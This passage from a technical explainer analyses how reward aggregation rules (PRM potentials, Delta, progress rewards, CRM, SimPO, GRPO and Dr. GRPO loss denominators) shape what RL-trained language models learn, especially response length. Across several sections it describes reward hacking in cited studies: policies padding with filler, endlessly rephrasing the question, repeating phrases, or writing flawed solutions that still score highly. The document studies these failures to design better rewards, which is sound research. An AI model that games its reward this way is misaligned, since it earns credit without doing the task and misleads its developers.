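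A developer who uses a PRM as the potential therefore has to choose the final potential. All responses to a prompt start with the same potential. If the final potential is zero, they all receive the same total from the PRM, and only the outcome reward decides which is best. If the final potential is the PRM's last score, the total is that score plus a constant, so the PRM affects which response is best only through its last score.

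### The algebra of Delta

Gao and colleagues' Delta rule looks like potential-based shaping with the sign reversed. If rₖ is the PRM's score for step k of K, step k earns rₖ − rₖ₊₁. The second-to-last step earns its full score, and the last step earns only the success reward. For scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, this gives:

| Step | PRM score | Delta reward | Return from this step |
|---|---|---|---|
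| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The individual rewards are odd. Step 2 earns the most because the step after it was bad. But the returns are what training uses, and each return is the step's own score:

(rₖ − rₖ₊₁) + (rₖ₊₁ − rₖ₊₂) + … + r_{K−1} = rₖ.

The success reward is added at every step. The process reward for the whole solution is therefore just the first step's score, which can't exceed 1.

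Under Delta, filler doesn't raise the returns of earlier steps, as it does under a plain sum. Gao and colleagues checked this on the padded solutions described earlier, and Delta kept the return bounded. That result was almost guaranteed, because the padded solutions kept the original first step and so have the same total as the originals if the answer is still right.

The total is a poor guide to what a policy learns from Delta, however. Policy-gradient methods leave earlier rewards out of a step's return on the assumption that the step can't affect them. Under Delta, it can, because the reward for step k includes the score of step k + 1. Counting that term would cancel step k + 1's own score, and only the first step would receive any credit from the PRM. Since training leaves it out, every step except the last is pushed towards a high score of its own.

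A policy can still exploit this. Suppose it is ready to write a correct final answer, worth 5. Writing a filler sentence that scores 0.95 before answering raises its return from that point from 5 to 5.95, and another such sentence would add 0.95 again. A safe remark that scores 0.95 also beats a useful step that scores 0.7, unless choosing the remark lowers the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points (0.25 / 5).

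Training with Delta stayed stable for five epochs, so this pull was evidently weak in practice. Applying Clip first should remove most of it, because filler steps that score above the threshold then have a process return of zero, the same as finishing. This is a good reason to use Clip and Delta together.

### Progress under another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step should earn the change it makes to the chance of success. The chance they use is that of a separate *prover* policy μ, which tries to finish the solution from each point. The progress reward for a step is

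A^μ = (μ's chance of success after the step) − (μ's chance before it).

During training, each step receives a reward of Q^π + αA^μ, where Q^π is the trained policy's own chance of success after the step, A^μ measures the step's progress, and α sets the weight of that progress.

The prover has to differ from the trained policy, because adding the policy's own progress to the outcome signal would scale that signal up without changing its direction. This progress is Q^π minus the policy's chance of success before the step, and the subtracted term is only a baseline. Setlur and colleagues make this point against VinePPO, a concurrent method that estimates the policy's own progress from fresh completions. But the equivalence holds only on average, and better estimates can still make training less noisy.

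A very strong prover is no use either, because it succeeds from almost anywhere. One family of provers makes the trade-off easy to calculate. A best-of-K prover samples K completions from the trained policy and keeps a right one if there is any, so a chance of q becomes 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Suppose a good step raises q from 0.1 to 0.2:

| Prover | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
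| K = 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| K = 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| K = 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

In their search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, K = 4 worked better than K = 2 or K = 32. They also prove a bound on how much a policy improves, which rises when the prover separates the policy's steps more sharply, provided the prover doesn't rank those steps too differently from the policy. A model weaker than the policy can meet both conditions. When they trained Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, the 2-billion model was the better prover for both.

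Progress rewards give about zero for filler such as restating the question, because restating it doesn't change the prover's chance of solving the problem. When Setlur and colleagues instead used a strong prover's chance of success itself as the reward, the policy learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. Each rephrasing scored highly because the prover could still solve the problem afterwards.

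Reported accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, a large gain for 2024, when earlier attempts to use automatically labelled PRMs in training had added only 1% to 2%. Training needed about a sixth as many samples to match the outcome-only result, and the trained policy solved problems that the starting model had failed in 256 attempts. The accuracy and sample comparisons are with outcome rewards, so they don't separate the benefit of rewarding changes from the benefit of having any dense reward.

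The method works only because the rewards do not telescope during training. If each step's return included all later progress, and the prover's chances of success were exact, the return would equal the outcome minus the prover's chance of success before that step, which is an outcome reward with a baseline. Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress, so the prover can change what the policy learns, but they lose the guarantee of potential-based shaping. For example, a step still earns a reward if it sets up a method that the prover can finish but the policy can't.

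They used a fixed model to predict the prover's progress, and it kept helping even after the trained policy had begun to outperform the prover. They described choosing a good prover for a policy that keeps changing as "largely an open question".

### Conditional Reward Modeling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build the link to the outcome into the scorer. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), predicts h(t), the probability that step t makes the solution unrecoverable, given that it was still on track before. The chance that the solution is still on track after t steps is

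S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

With log S as the potential and no discounting, the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). If the four values of 1 − h are 0.98, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.9, the rewards are −0.02, −0.05, −0.92 and −0.11. They add up to −1.09, which is the logarithm of 0.335, the predicted chance of a right answer.

An ordinary PRM learns from each step's label separately. CRM also trains on the product, raising S at the last step for solutions with right answers and lowering it for the rest. For wrong solutions, it also learns which step was the first fatal one. Without that part of the training, choosing among 128 answers gave 38.2% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 56.6% for the full method.

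Zhang, Shan and colleagues cite the guarantee of Ng and colleagues, but it offers little assurance about the runs that use CRM alone. The potential at the last step, T, is log S(T) rather than zero. The task's own reward is also absent, so there is no original ranking of policies to preserve. The policy maximises a final score divided among the steps that produced it. This score is the logarithm of a product, so no step can earn more than zero, which again favours short replies.

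They compared reward hacking by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B without any check against known answers and tracking the reward, response length, accuracy, and a *repeat score*. The repeat score is the share of two-word sequences that repeat earlier ones, or the share of three-word sequences that do, whichever is higher. With an ordinary PRM, and with PQM, a scorer that learns to rank steps, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. Responses became very long and almost entirely repetitive. In one, the model broke off its solution and wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms" over and over. With CRM, training remained stable.

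The sign of the rewards could explain much of this difference, since summing rewards favours padding when they are positive, like an ordinary PRM's, but not when they are negative, like CRM's. However, when the researchers took the logarithm of the ordinary PRM's scores, so that these were never positive either, responses collapsed in length instead of growing. CRM's rewards have the same sign and are summed in the same way, yet its responses did not collapse. This is decent evidence that training the scorer on outcomes made it harder to exploit.

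Another variant uses 1 − h as each step's reward instead of its logarithm. This makes every reward positive, so summing them should favour long responses. But responses collapsed in length with this variant too, which the sum alone can't explain.

| Training reward, no known answers | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6% | 10.0% | 57.5% |
| Logarithm of ordinary PRM | 71.4% | 16.6% | 45.0% |
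| PURE (minimum) | 76.0% | 26.6% | 70.0% |
| CRM | 77.8% | 43.3% | 67.5% |

On AIME 2024, CRM solved 13 problems and PURE solved 8. Adding a reward for correct answers lowered CRM's AIME result to 10 problems but raised its results on the other two benchmarks, so a difference of a few AIME problems is weak evidence that one method is better.

### Errors at the endpoints

Telescoping removes the reward for length, but it also removes any averaging of the scorer's errors. Suppose each of ten step scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error in their mean is about 0.03, because the errors partly cancel. The error in their sum is about 0.32. For summed changes from a fixed starting score, the error is 0.1 and comes entirely from the last step, because the nine earlier errors cancel exactly, whatever their size.

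Single changes are noisier than single scores. The difference between two of these scores has an error of about 0.14, enough to hide a step that raises the chance of success by 0.05. Overrating one step also makes the next look worse than it is. These errors matter most in methods like Setlur and colleagues', which credit each step with its own change. If a step's return includes all later changes, the score before the step acts as a baseline, and only the last score can favour the wrong behaviour.

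Random error is a milder problem than overrating, because training pushes the policy toward whatever the scorer overrates. When Delta's step rewards are summed, only the first score remains, and a fluent opening sentence can raise it without solving anything. With forward changes, the last score remains, so anything that inflates a final score inflates this total equally. Tiwari and colleagues' policy, which learned to write flawed solutions with last scores above 0.8, would have earned the same totals from step-by-step changes, apart from a constant for each problem.

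## Learning token rewards from preferences between whole responses

People usually compare whole responses because judging every token would take too long. Their preferences don't show which tokens made a response better. Training a reward model to score tokens therefore requires an assumption about how token scores combine into a response score, so an aggregation rule shapes the token scores before any policy trains on them.

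### The rule inside the loss

The standard loss for a pair of responses, −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), comes from the *Bradley-Terry model* of comparisons. To learn token scores, developers replace each response's single score with an aggregation function f:

loss = −log σ( f(r₁⁺, …, r_T⁺) − f(r₁⁻, …, r_S⁻) ).

Suppose the preferred response has T tokens, and let g be the probability the model gives to the rejected response being better. If a response's score is the sum of its token scores, each update raises every token score in the preferred response in proportion to g. If it is the mean, the increase is proportional to g/T. If it is the minimum, the update raises only the lowest token score.

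Suppose one response has 5 tokens, the other has 15, and every token starts with a score of 0.5. The sums are 2.5 and 7.5. If people preferred the longer response, the sums already give that preference a probability of 99.3%, so g is 0.007 and the model learns almost nothing about which tokens were good. If they preferred the shorter one, g is 0.993, and training must lower the scores of the longer response's tokens a lot to offset their number. With the mean, g is 0.5 in both cases, so the model has to use the responses' content to fit the preference.

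The aggregation rule also determines whether the scores have a meaningful zero. As shown earlier, adding a constant to every score can change which of two responses has the higher sum, but not which has the higher mean or minimum. If scores are summed, preferences between responses of different lengths therefore help to fix the constant. If they are averaged, the preferences don't constrain it, so a reward model can fit them perfectly with scores that are all positive or all negative.

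### Replacing the sum

In *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that summing rewards suits robots that should stay upright as long as possible, but not tasks such as summarising. Their token scores lay between 0 and 1, so longer texts tended to have higher totals. They illustrated this with two texts, of 5 and 15 tokens, in which every token scores 1. They also tried three alternatives to the sum, and the table extends their example to all four rules. C is the average length of the texts compared, here 10, and β is a temperature, which they set to 2.

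| Rule | Formula | 5 tokens | 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Σ rₜ | 5 | 15 |
| Average | (C / T) · Σ rₜ | 10 | 10 |
| Soft maximum | C · β · log Σ exp(rₜ / β) | 42.2 | 64.2 |
| Soft minimum | −C · β · log Σ exp(−rₜ / β) | −22.2 | −44.2 |

Only the average treats the two texts equally. The soft maximum and soft minimum add up exponentials without dividing by the number of tokens, so they depend on length. At β = 2, a text more than 1.65 times as long as another has the higher soft maximum and the lower soft minimum, whatever its token scores. Yang and colleagues describe the minimum as unaffected by length, but that is not true of this formula.

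They tested the rules on news summaries, using an automatic measure instead of people to rank three sampled summaries of each article. The results below are ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. T5-small and T5-base are two sizes of an older Google model.

| Rule | CNN/DailyMail, T5-small | XSum, T5-small | CNN/DailyMail, T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|
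| Average | 40.94 | 33.62 | 43.09 |
| Soft minimum | 40.78 | 33.57 | 42.92 |
| Sum | 40.70 | 33.27 | 42.86 |
| Soft maximum | 39.98 | 32.50 | 42.38 |

The order is the same in all three columns, and the two rules that favour longer text come last. The average's lead over the sum is small, though. With T5-small on CNN/DailyMail it is 0.24 points, while replacing token scores with one score per summary lowered performance by 0.74 points. Changing the soft minimum's temperature from 0.25 to 4 made almost no difference, although it makes the length effect 16 times larger. This may be because the sampled summaries had similar lengths.

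Yang and colleagues also trained a model to write five-word prompts that help another model classify text. Good prompts for sorting news often contained a keyword such as "Tags" or "Category", so the maximum seemed well suited to the task. The maximum did slightly better than the average on two of three datasets and worse on the third, but all the differences were within the variation between runs. At β = 2, the rules barely differ when length is fixed. For token scores of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the soft maximum is 0.24, the average is 0.20 and the soft minimum is 0.16, leaving out the constant that depends only on length.

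Neither task could show whether a policy would pad its responses, because the prompts had a fixed length and the summarising model learned from human-written summaries, using the token scores only to weight each word. The experiments show that the aggregation rule affects how useful the learned scores are, but they don't show how a policy would exploit those scores.

### Learned as an average, maximised as a sum

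Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to PPO in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*. They scored short phrases, called *segments*, because single tokens are often fragments of words, which are hard to judge alone. A segment starts wherever the original model is very uncertain about the next token.

They chose the average after looking at their preference data, where the preferred responses seemed better on average and contained key phrases. For example, the preferred answer to a question about the longest-lived trees named bristlecone pines, while the rejected one discussed soil and climate. This example also supports using the maximum, since one phrase answers the question. They note that other data may need a different rule.

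PPO then maximised the sum of the segment rewards, so the rule changed between the two stages. Consider three responses:

| Response | Segments | Average | Sum | Sum after subtracting 1 from each score | Sum after subtracting 0.6 from each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 0.6 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Long | 15 | 0.6 | 9 | −6 | 0 |
| Short and better | 5 | 0.8 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

The reward model rates the first two responses equally, but the long one gets three times the return under PPO. It also gets a higher return than the better response, which reverses the preference the model learned. Subtracting 1 from every score would fit the human comparisons just as well, because the averages would stay in the same order, but the long response would then have the lowest return of the three.

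Subtracting the average segment's score, 0.6 here, restores the right order. Yin and colleagues did something similar. They found that segment scores depend on position, because openings such as greetings tend to score low. Subtracting one overall mean would penalise every polite opening. They instead used 60,000 examples from the preference data to fit the mean and standard deviation of the scores at each relative position p:

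mean(p) = w · log p + b,

with a similar formula for the standard deviation. They subtracted the mean for a segment's position from its score and divided by the standard deviation. Finally, they split each segment's reward evenly among its tokens, which leaves the total unchanged.

Adding segments raises the score again once the policy writes better segments than those used to fit the formula, as with Hou and colleagues' frozen average. In the example, a response with 15 segments scoring 0.7 each would total 1.5 after the subtraction and beat the better short response, despite having a lower average.

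### What the segment rewards did to length

The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates include a statistical correction for response length. Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters and Llama 3 has 8 billion.

| Reward used in PPO | Phi-3-mini, win rate | Characters | Llama 3, win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.89% | 1,473 | 16.31% | 1,221 |
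| One score per response | 27.05% | 2,164 | 21.20% | 2,218 |
| Score per token | 27.82% | 1,940 | 23.84% | 1,744 |
| Score per segment | 31.05% | 2,257 | 25.11% | 2,264 |

On two models, segment rewards gave the best win rates and responses only 2% to 4% longer than those from a single score. On a third model, an earlier checkpoint of Phi-3.1-mini, the responses were 16% longer. Switching from average to sum did not cause runaway padding, but all these runs used the correction for position.

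Further runs with Phi-3-mini changed one part of the method at a time:

| Change to the segment method | Win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.05% | 2,257 |
| No normalisation | 19.64% | 2,446 |
| One mean and standard deviation for all segments | 17.34% | 2,420 |
| Mean and standard deviation of final segments | 20.30% | 2,551 |
| No splitting of rewards among tokens | 25.98% | 2,666 |
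| Full segment reward repeated at every token | 26.34% | 1,795 |
| Average of the segment scores, given once at the end | 27.15% | 2,079 |

Without normalisation, almost all the improvement in win rate disappeared and responses became 8% longer. Subtracting one overall mean did no better, so the arbitrary zero point can't be the only reason. If later segments score above that mean, a policy past the opening still gains by continuing, which would fit the longer responses. The experiments did not test this directly.

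The run without splitting gave each response the same total reward as the full method did, but its responses were 18% longer. As in Hou and colleagues' recommender, length depended on the training details as well as the aggregation rule.

In the last row, PPO maximised the same average that the reward model had learned. This removed the mismatch and gave shorter responses, but it also removed the dense feedback, and the win rate fell by about four points. Dividing every segment's reward by the number of segments would keep both the average and the dense feedback, but Yin and colleagues did not report that run.

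In the reverse mismatch, a reward model trained on whole responses scored individual segments. Responses shrank to 691 characters and the win rate fell to 14.39%, below the starting model's. Training a model only to compare finished responses doesn't ensure that its scores for unfinished ones can sensibly be added up.

### The sum inside DPO

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It takes the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which makes a response's probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β), and solves it for the reward:

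R(y) = β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy directly. This *implicit reward* is a sum of the same terms as the KL charge described earlier:

β · [log(p₁ / q₁) + log(p₂ / q₂) + … + log(p_T / q_T)],

where pₜ and qₜ are again the token's probabilities under the policy and the original model. As before, a token whose probability has not changed adds nothing.

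Response length still affects the update. If the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the update contains 200 terms that raise probabilities and 100 that lower them, all with the same weight. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) point out in *SimPO* that longer responses can therefore dominate training.

Their method, SimPO, replaces the sum with an average and drops the original model. The reward is

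(β / T) · log π(y),

and the loss also requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed margin.

Averaging matters more once the reward omits the original model. Each token's reward is then a log probability, which is never positive, so longer responses tend to have lower sums. Suppose a preferred response has 100 tokens, a rejected one has 50, and both average −1 per token. The sums are −100 and −50. To reverse that order by changing only the preferred response, training must raise its average above −0.5, which takes a typical token's probability from 37% to more than 61%. With averages, the responses start tied, so any increase is enough. If people preferred the shorter response instead, the sum would already rank the pair correctly by a wide margin, so training on it would change the model little.

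Training on the sum therefore concentrates on pairs in which the longer response won, and makes long text more probable. A policy that maximised the sum of these negative scores would instead stop early. An aggregation rule's bias can reverse when the rule is part of the learning loss, because the learned scores have to compensate for the bias.

Meng and colleagues tested this with two versions of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model. The first two columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last column gives the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log probability, measured on the base version.

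| Method | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 0.59 |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 0.34 |
| SimPO with a sum | 11.9% | 19.1% | 0.82 |

The version that summed token rewards wrote long, repetitive text. Its correlation with length is higher than DPO's, which suggests that comparing each token with the original model, as DPO does, already cancels part of the length effect.

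SimPO's averaging did not generally make responses shorter than those from DPO, which sums. On AlpacaEval 2, responses from the base version of Mistral averaged 1,868 characters with SimPO and 1,477 with DPO. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3, the averages were nearly equal, at 1,825 and 1,837. SimPO's higher win rate is therefore weak evidence that DPO's sum makes its responses long, though it is good evidence for averaging over summing when the reward leaves out the original model.

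### Where DPO's extra length comes from

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human comparisons of conversations and summaries. The preferred responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. The trained model's responses were about twice as long, well outside the range of the training data. In one run this happened within the first tenth of an epoch. Smaller values of β gave longer responses.

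The implicit reward had little or no relation to length on the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the policy's own responses. Park and colleagues conclude that the policy exploits errors in the implicit reward on unfamiliar text.

However, part of the correlation between implicit reward and length is automatic. As with the KL penalty, tokens sampled from the policy add zero or more on average, so the implicit reward tends to grow with length even if the policy has learned no preference for longer text. The doubling of response length is stronger evidence of a problem than the correlation.

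Their remedy subtracts α for every token from the reward that the policy maximises. In the DPO loss, this adds α(T − S) to the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected responses, where T and S are their respective lengths in tokens. With α = 0.01, the added term is 1 when the preferred response is 100 tokens longer, which by itself would give that response a 73% predicted chance of winning. The policy therefore learns less from that pair and more from pairs in which the shorter response won.

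At the same β, the penalty shortened responses without significantly changing their win rate as judged by GPT-4, even though GPT-4 tends to rate longer text higher. Ordinary DPO needed a larger β to produce responses of similar length, and the penalty gave win rates up to 20% higher than those runs on conversations and 15% higher on summaries.

Later comparisons support a modest benefit. When Meng and colleagues tried Park and colleagues' penalty on the base version of Mistral, responses were 10% shorter than with DPO and the length-corrected win rate rose from 15.1% to 17.4%. On three other models, the penalty changed the win rate by less than a point, and one of those changes was a decrease. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also changes how DPO treats length, and reports better results with responses 10% to 40% shorter.

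### Step scores from the same sum

The terms of DPO's sum can also serve as dense rewards. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, call the result an *implicit PRM*. They train a language model π to judge whole solutions as right or wrong, using β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) as its score, so nobody has to label the steps. The sum of the token terms up to token t is a running score qₜ, and a step's reward is the change in q over that step.

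The running score has an exact interpretation:

qₜ = β · log E[exp(R(y) / β)],

where the average E is over the ways in which π₀ could finish the solution from that point, and R is the model's score for the finished solution. This lies between the average and the highest final score among those completions, and β determines where. The identity holds for any two language models, however badly trained, so it shows only that the step scores agree with the model's own final score. If that score is wrong, the step scores share the error.

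These step rewards add up to the final score. Yuan and colleagues trained the model on that sum but ranked solutions by their lowest step reward. Despite this mismatch, their implicit PRM chose better answers to competition problems than their version of Math-Shepherd, with less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it further.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the same sum to agents, treating each action as a step. It replaces π₀ with the latest saved copy of the policy, so an action gets a positive reward if the scoring model gives it a higher probability than that copy does.

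Filler adds nothing to the sum if both models give it the same probability, but the sum has no upper limit. With β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used, a token earns about 0.035 if the scoring model gives it twice the probability that π₀ does. A hundred such tokens earn 3.5, whether or not they help solve the problem. PRIME, a training method that uses these token rewards, counters this by continuing to train the scoring model on whether the policy's latest answers are right. If padded solutions start to give wrong answers, their scores should fall, but padding that leaves the answer right produces no training signal to lower them.

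## How the training loss averages over tokens

Even when the reward is a single outcome score, GRPO gives every token the response's advantage. The loss then combines the token terms using a separate rule, which leaves the reward unchanged but determines how strongly each response, and each token in it, changes the policy.

### Three denominators

Suppose a group has G responses, and response i has Tᵢ tokens and advantage Aᵢ. Leaving aside the limit on the size of updates, each token contributes ρᵢₜAᵢ, where ρᵢₜ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. Three common rules add up the same terms and divide by different amounts:

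- GRPO divides by each response's length: (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ ρᵢₜAᵢ
- DAPO, a method from 2025, divides by the number of tokens in the group: (1 / Σᵢ Tᵢ) Σᵢ Σₜ ρᵢₜAᵢ
- Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") divides by a constant C, such as the maximum response length: (1 / GC) Σᵢ Σₜ ρᵢₜAᵢ

The number of tokens in the group is G times the average length, so DAPO in effect divides by the average length. The table applies the three rules to two wrong answers, each with an advantage of −1, and leaves out the factor 1/G. The group's average length is 550 tokens and C is 2,000.

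| Denominator | Per token, 100-token answer | Per token, 1,000-token answer | Whole 100-token answer | Whole 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own length (GRPO) | −0.01 | −0.001 | −1 | −1 |
| Group average (DAPO) | −0.0018 | −0.0018 | −0.18 | −1.8 |
| Constant (Dr. GRPO) | −0.0005 | −0.0005 | −0.05 | −0.5 |

GRPO gives both answers the same total penalty, so it discourages each token of the long one only a tenth as much. If both answers are right, it encourages each token of the short one ten times as much. The other two rules weight all tokens in the group equally, so the long answer gets ten times the total weight. These ratios matter more than the absolute sizes because AdamW, the usual optimiser, largely cancels a constant factor.

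### Why dividing by length changes what training favours

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO after deriving the gradient of the expected reward. Because a response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, the gradient is the average of

(R − b) · Σₜ ∇log π(token t),

where R is the reward and b is the baseline. No division by length appears, and a constant denominator only rescales the result. Dividing by T instead gives the update that would follow from a reward of (R − b) / T, with b held fixed. The baseline is no longer harmless, because b / T depends on how much the policy writes.

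Suppose half the answers to a problem are right, so b is 0.5, and the policy is stuck after 500 tokens. Stopping there with a wrong answer scores −0.5 / 500 = −0.001. Writing another 500 useless tokens first scores −0.5 / 1,000 = −0.0005, so the longer answer scores higher. With a constant denominator, both score the same.

Dividing by response length can also discourage useful work. Suppose the policy has an answer after 500 tokens with a 70% chance of being right, and 500 more tokens of checking would raise that to 85%. Stopping is worth 0.2 / 500 = 0.0004, and checking is worth 0.35 / 1,000 = 0.00035. Checking is worth more than stopping only if it raises the chance above 90%. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for a single response with a positive advantage, GRPO's loss favours ending one token earlier.

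With a constant denominator, one response of 10,000 tokens carries as much weight as a hundred responses of 100 tokens, so chance differences in a few long responses can dominate an update. *VL Norm* (2025) shows that the denominators in GRPO and DAPO bias the gradient, while Dr. GRPO's constant denominator makes it noisier. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same trade-off.

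### Longer wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using only an outcome reward. Responses got longer under both methods as the reward rose. When the reward's growth slowed, responses kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO kept their length under control. On five benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model also became more verbose under GRPO than under Dr. GRPO.

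These runs do not isolate the effect of the denominator, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all or nearly none of the answers are right. The researchers also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of 30 problems. This shows that training with a constant denominator can work well, but it is not a comparison with GRPO.

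They also found that the PPO code in five popular open-source projects divides the loss by response length, even though PPO's formula does not. Some earlier reports of responses growing longer under PPO therefore aren't independent evidence that better reasoning causes the growth.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only*, trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the policy combines given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer, while right answers grew only slightly. A simpler method that raised the probability of right answers and lowered that of wrong ones behaved similarly. When the researchers trained only on right answers, lengths stayed roughly constant, but accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 71.4% for GRPO.

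Leaving only the longest responses out of training can make responses grow even longer. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) tried an existing method meant to shorten responses, which samples 16 and trains on the shortest eight. On both models they tested, responses eventually became longer than with ordinary DAPO training. They suggest that the policy no longer learned from long wrong answers. GRPO has a milder form of this problem, because it penalizes each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one. With the shortest-eight method, training still lowers the probability of tokens in short wrong answers, but the longest answers have no effect at all.

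### The balance between right and wrong answers

Averaging over all tokens keeps the penalty per token from shrinking in long wrong answers, but it lets length affect the balance between encouraging right answers and discouraging wrong ones. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this *sign-length coupling*. If half the answers in a group are wrong, and they are on average twice as long as the right ones, they get two-thirds of the total weight.

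GRPO's rule gives equal weight to responses with the same size of advantage, regardless of length. With right-or-wrong rewards, positive and negative advantages therefore balance exactly, but a detailed 2,000-token solution counts no more than a 20-token guess.

Their alternative averages over the tokens in right answers and the tokens in wrong answers separately, then weights each average by the number of responses of that kind. The table shows each response's share of the total weight in a group of four responses with advantages of +1 and −1.

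| Response | Tokens | Token averaging | Response averaging | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Right | 600 | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Wrong | 500 | 17% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Wrong | 1,500 | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |

Balanced Aggregation splits the weight equally between right and wrong answers, as GRPO's rule does, while treating every token within a kind alike.

Huang and colleagues trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems, for 500 steps each, and changed only the averaging rule. Each cell gives the highest accuracy during training followed by the accuracy at the last step, both averaged over six benchmarks.

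| Model and training set | Response averaging | Token averaging | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.78% / 34.46% | 35.95% / 33.64% | 36.34% / 34.24% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.05% / 31.72% | 35.39% / 32.92% | 34.23% / 33.19% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.47% / 44.81% | 48.76% / 43.60% | 49.28% / 46.95% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.12% / 46.14% | 48.42% / 43.49% | 48.79% / 46.40% |

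The improvement is less consistent in the table than the abstract claims. Balanced Aggregation has the best final accuracy in three of the four rows and the best peak accuracy in two. Its leads in final accuracy are 2.14 points in one row and less than 0.3 in the other two. The paper's claim about stability has better support, because token averaging lost more accuracy after its peak than either alternative in all four rows.

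The paper explains the difference between the models with two measurements. Response lengths varied more for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which makes response averaging (weighting each response equally) more harmful. The length gap between wrong and right answers was larger for Qwen3-1.7B, which makes token averaging more harmful. This explanation fits the final-step results on Polaris, but on DAPO-17k response averaging finished ahead for both models.

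Nohara and colleagues found that GRPO's rule trained unstably on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where the standard deviation of response lengths for the same problem was 1.10 times the mean. Training was stable on a model that had already learned to write long reasoning, where the ratio was 0.45. The rule weights each token by 1/T, where T is the response's length, so the weights vary more when lengths do. In the unstable runs, wrong answers also became much longer than right ones.

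The gradient of the expected reward sums over every token, so a longer response should move more token probabilities. Sign-length coupling is therefore not a bias as Liu, Chen and colleagues use the word. Balanced Aggregation departs from the expected-reward gradient to get a steadier balance.

The paper's evidence from the loss curves is also less independent than it looks. Under token averaging, the loss for Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed well above zero. At the start of an update, every ρ is 1, so the loss is proportional to the average length of wrong answers minus that of right ones. A positive loss therefore confirms that wrong answers were longer on average, but doesn't show that this harmed training.

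### GSPO and shrinking responses

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO) replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response:

s = (π(y) / π_old(y))^(1/T).

Here π_old is the policy that generated the response y. GSPO also applies the limit on updates to whole responses, so a response outside the limit can lose all its influence on the update. GSPO's gradient still contains GRPO's factor of 1/T.

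Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, multiply each response's loss by its length, which cancels that factor. Their method, LUSPO, makes responses longer than GSPO does:

| Model | Method | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
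| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

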